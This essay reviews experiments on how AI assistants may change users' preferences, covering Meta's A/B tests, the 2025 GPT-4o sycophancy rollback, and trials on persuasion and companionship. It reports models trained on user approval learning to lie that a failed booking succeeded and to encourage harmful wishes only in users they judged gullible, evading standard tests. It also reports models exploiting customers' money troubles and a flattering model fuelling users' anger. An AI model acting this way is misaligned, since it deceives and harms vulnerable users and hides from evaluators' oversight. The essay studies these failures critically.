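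*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more informative version of this comparison, which Meta uses with paid annotators. At each turn, the annotator compares two replies, and the system continues the conversation with one of them at random, regardless of which the annotator preferred. If each reply has a one in two chance of being used, an analyst could measure how the choice of reply affects the rest of the conversation.

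Live tests of whole models come closest to the experiments that recommender companies run. Meta lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To test a new model, it typically gives the model to a random 10% of traffic, keeps another 10% on the current model, and compares the two groups after seven days. Meta assigns these probabilities, so it knows them exactly. Between August 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new models increased use of the characters.

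Nie and colleagues measure "breadth", roughly how regularly people use the characters, and "depth", how much they use them. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Depth counts only people who used the characters during the week, so a model that drove away light users could raise depth without anyone chatting more. The test also lasted only seven days, which leaves little time for people to change.

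### Why free text makes support harder

Suppose an engineer wants to use one model's logs to estimate how people would respond to another, and the two models' word choices are so similar that each token's importance weight has a mean square of 1.01. For a 200-token reply, the weight's mean square is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3, so a million logged replies are about as informative as 137,000 replies from the new model. If the mean square per token is 1.05 instead, the million logged replies are about as informative as 58 from the new model.

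A conversation with ten 200-token replies has 2,000 tokens from the assistant. Even at a factor of 1.01 per token, a million logged conversations would give far less information about the new model than one conversation with it. The weights can grow as much in a single chat as they do over months of recommendations. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens when sampling, so some replies the new model would write may have had no chance of appearing in the log.

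One remedy is to treat similar replies as the same action, much as the Bing researchers weighted sets of ads instead of the scores behind them. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that chooses a prompt (an instruction) for a language model and logs how the user responds to the resulting sentence. With many possible prompts, the weights become very large, and the system may never have tried some prompts. The paper's method weights groups of similar sentences, so the log only has to contain something close to what the new policy would produce. The paper reports a fivefold performance gain on a benchmark for generating film descriptions.

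Larger groups reduce the noise, but they combine similarly worded sentences that may affect people differently, such as "I would leave him" and "I wouldn't leave him." Kiyohara and colleagues also want to generate text that gets better immediate feedback, such as clicks, and do not study changes in users.

Another remedy is to study a few features of the text, such as its topic or sentiment. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) separates these features from the rest of the text using the internal representation from which the model generated it. *Supervised Learning Objectives for High-Dimensional Treatment Effects* (2026) argues that most such approaches make the researcher choose the features in advance and discard other relevant information. But it also cites a proof by Kramer and colleagues that meaningful estimates are impossible for very high-dimensional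 treatments without sparsity (roughly, the assumption that only a few features matter), so some simplification is unavoidable.

Researchers can avoid most of this difficulty by randomizing a setting instead of the words. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme it was warm, joked and claimed to have feelings, and at the other it was cold and formal. Each person got one of five settings. The model could still write many different replies, but the analysis only had to compare the five settings.

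### Memory as personalization

An assistant's reply can't ignore the user's profile as easily as a random slot in a video feed can, because it has to answer what the user has just written. An assistant with memory may also draw on records of months of earlier conversations, which are part of the system's state *S* in the earlier notation. If a user asks for relationship advice more and more often, she may have acquired a taste for it, or the assistant may be giving better advice because it has a record of her divorce.

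A company could hold the state fixed by starting a new conversation with memory switched off and showing everyone the same question and answers. Randomizing memory is less artificial. Kirk and colleagues gave the model access to previous chats for some people but not others, which resembles the Freeze design for recommenders. People noticed the difference, rating the model's memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without.

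Access nevertheless had no detectable effect on most outcomes, including how much people liked the model and how they felt after a month. It made them see the model as slightly more like a friend, by three points on a 100-point scale. So personalization may have had little influence in that trial, where people chatted for five to ten minutes each weekday. It could matter more for an assistant that holds years of records.

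### A live test that missed the problem

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they seemed to want to hear. OpenAI said it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

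Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their use of ChatGPT suggested that they liked the new version. The company's offline tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.

Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model reported that the updated model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the positive results, and it launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

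The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

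The live test may well have measured correctly what people liked at first. OpenAI does not claim that the update changed anyone's preferences, and four days would have been too short to tell. After the rollback, when all users had the same version again, OpenAI could have run a small post-period test by comparing people in the A/B test with everyone else. The people in the A/B test had presumably used the sycophantic version for longer, though the extra exposure may have been too brief to have a measurable effect.

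### What models learn from approval

Five months before this episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what can happen when developers train a model on users' approval. The researchers included Carroll and Dragan, who had earlier proposed comparing preference changes with safe shifts. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, over repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, a second model produced the users' ratings, and training made the approved replies more likely.

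The original model behaved well in nearly all the test settings. Randomly sampling its replies was still enough for training to find harmful ones that simulated users approved of. In one setting, a ticket-booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Simulated users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

In another setting, users told the model about a harmful wish, such as to use drugs. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that they approved when the model encouraged the wish, while the others approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified gameable users from their background descriptions, most of which implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result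 held even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this. In the 2% case, the model scored the same as it had before training, because an average over ordinary prompts hides harm to a small group. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75% of it. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the booking and started talking people out of their trips, which is a subtler problem.

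All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues programmed the gameable ones to reward harmful behavior. They argue that a few real users probably give such feedback too. The conversations lasted only one or two turns because training on longer ones was unstable. The experiments therefore show how a model can learn to treat people differently, but not whether this would change what those people want.

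Later work supports parts of this account. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on people's preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among high-reward replies. Meta has been cautious about using live feedback. Nie and colleagues found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, and relied mainly on trained annotators for the reward. They predicted whether users would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to select training examples.

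*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models would exploit vulnerable customers on behalf of a business. The researchers first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then told it to promote the other. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. At first, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, it used the customer's money troubles as a reason to take the voucher.

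Across 619,600 replies, 14 of the 15 models promoted the business's option, and 12 used customers' distress or lack of money to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies. Among the nine open models, the rate of exploitation rose by 10.4 percentage points when customers mentioned money troubles rather than saying that money was no problem. The study shows that many recent models can tailor pressure to a weakness the customer mentions, but not that they learned to do so from feedback, because the businesses' instructions produced this behaviour.

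Whether that pressure works is a separate question. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. These advisers raised the odds that people chose the worse option five- to eightfold, but people still rated them as helpful, so satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the problem. Jiang and colleagues also cite *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. It found that a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

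### Persuasion in one conversation

A chatbot can change someone's answer to a question without changing what she wants in general. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to shift the rating, and another four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

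When people had rated an act above the midpoint, the chatbot argued for leniency. Their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. When they had rated it below the midpoint, the chatbot argued for strictness, and the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though that comparison included only 26 people. Ratings in the control conversations hardly changed.

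Extreme answers tend to become more moderate when people are asked again, which would produce the same pattern without any persuasion. The control acts would not reveal this, because their average rating was near the middle and movements up and down would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out. If so, the effect lasted for two weeks, but it was measured on the same acts people had discussed, and there was little consistent change in how severely people wanted those acts punished. People may have remembered a good argument about the manager without changing their wider values. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade them, and most assistants are not.

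Ordinary help with a decision seems to have a shorter-lived effect. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 200 American adults, some of whom thought through a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They gave more weight to personal concerns than people who used a non-interactive AI control, even though nobody had told the assistants to favour any values. The shift had faded by the next task.

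Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured a preference more directly. People first said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

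Shi and colleagues present this gap as evidence that using AI makes people more likely to choose it again. But their counts show that 67.7% of the AI group had chosen AI at the start, so that group's preference for AI rose by only about two points. Among people who talked to a stranger, it fell from 62.2% to 45.5%, so most of the gap came from that group becoming more willing to choose a human. Participants answered immediately after the conversation, so the result doesn't show whether the change lasted.

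### Studies that last a month

Shi and colleagues also report a trial, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal matters with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. They could choose both.

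| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Overall, the share of people who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The comparison between randomly assigned topics is more informative. After adjusting for initial answers, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.4).

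However, the personal and non-personal groups already differed by 11 points at the start, which would rarely happen by chance with about 330 people in each. The analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. People who liked the idea of confiding in an AI may have been more likely to finish the trial when that was their task. Adjusting for initial answers helps, but the people who finished may still differ in other ways.

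*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same trial, covers loneliness and dependence. With time spent held constant, people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who discussed anything they liked (by 0.03 on a four-point scale), but slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06 on a five-point scale). A growing preference for confiding in AI is evidently a different outcome from emotional dependence on it.

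Fang and colleagues found much stronger links with heavy use. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But people chose how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how using ChatGPT compares with using no chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial with a clearer comparison between versions of a model. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to Llama-3.1-70B, set to one of the five levels of relationship-seeking, for five to ten minutes each weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. A company that relied on first-session ratings would have greatly overestimated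 the long-term appeal of the relationship-seeking versions.

People's desire for the warmer versions did not fade in the same way. Those who had used them felt about six points sadder when conversations ended. At the end of the month, they also expressed 5.8 points more interest in future AI companionship (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). The effects peaked at a moderate level of warmth. After a month, the warmer versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional health, and the estimate ruled out an effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

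This is the best evidence here that months of contact with an assistant could change what people want, although it covers only four weeks. The cold versions may have contributed to the gap by putting people off AI companionship. People also answered while they were still using their version or were about to lose it, and sadness rose most in the final week, so the desire might have disappeared soon afterwards.

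In a second trial, the same researchers added a delay, giving 1,506 other people one conversation and questioning them a month later. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on interest in AI companionship (the estimated gap was 1.3 points). Repeated contact may be necessary for a lasting change, but the two trials differ in both the amount of contact and the delay, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them.

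*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to regular use of either a companion chatbot or word games, then surveyed them four weeks after the study ended. In the chatbot group, 14 of 65 people said they had kept using the chatbot, compared with 40 of 65 who had kept playing the games. The chatbot was therefore less habit-forming than the games. However, six of the 14 were still using the chatbot, and a study this small could easily miss a strong attachment in a few people.

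### Which designs would transfer

A long experiment with a post-period would work for AI assistants with few changes. A company could randomly assign people to one of two model versions for three months, then give everyone the same version with memory switched off and compare what the groups ask for and which answers they prefer.

In the final phase, the company could probe preferences by asking people in both groups to choose between a candid and a flattering answer to each of a fixed set of questions. Suppose 50% of one group and 51% of the other preferred the flattering answer. With one choice per person, the test would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, so OpenAI could easily find enough people. This design is an inference from the recommender experiments, and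 none of the studies above used it.

Keeping the versions fixed for three months would be harder. Meta deployed eight new models in about nine months, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. A company could instead fix one feature, such as the model's warmth, and keep updating everything else in both groups. It would also have to avoid training a shared model on both groups' conversations, which is a risk at companies like Meta that use live conversations to train their next model.

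Developers have published parts of such an experiment. Meta's tests assign people to different models, but only for a week. The trial with OpenAI lasted 28 days and assigned some people to a professional voice version of ChatGPT and others to a more emotionally engaging one, but it didn't move everyone to a common version before the final measurements. These companies or others may have run longer tests.

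Some AI companies let in outside assessors in late 2026, but it is also unclear whether those assessors can see data from live experiments. With access to a model, an assessor could test how it treats a simulated vulnerable customer, as Jiang and colleagues did. To find out whether the model had changed its users, the assessor would also need to know which version each person had used and for how long, and how people from each group later responded to the same answers.
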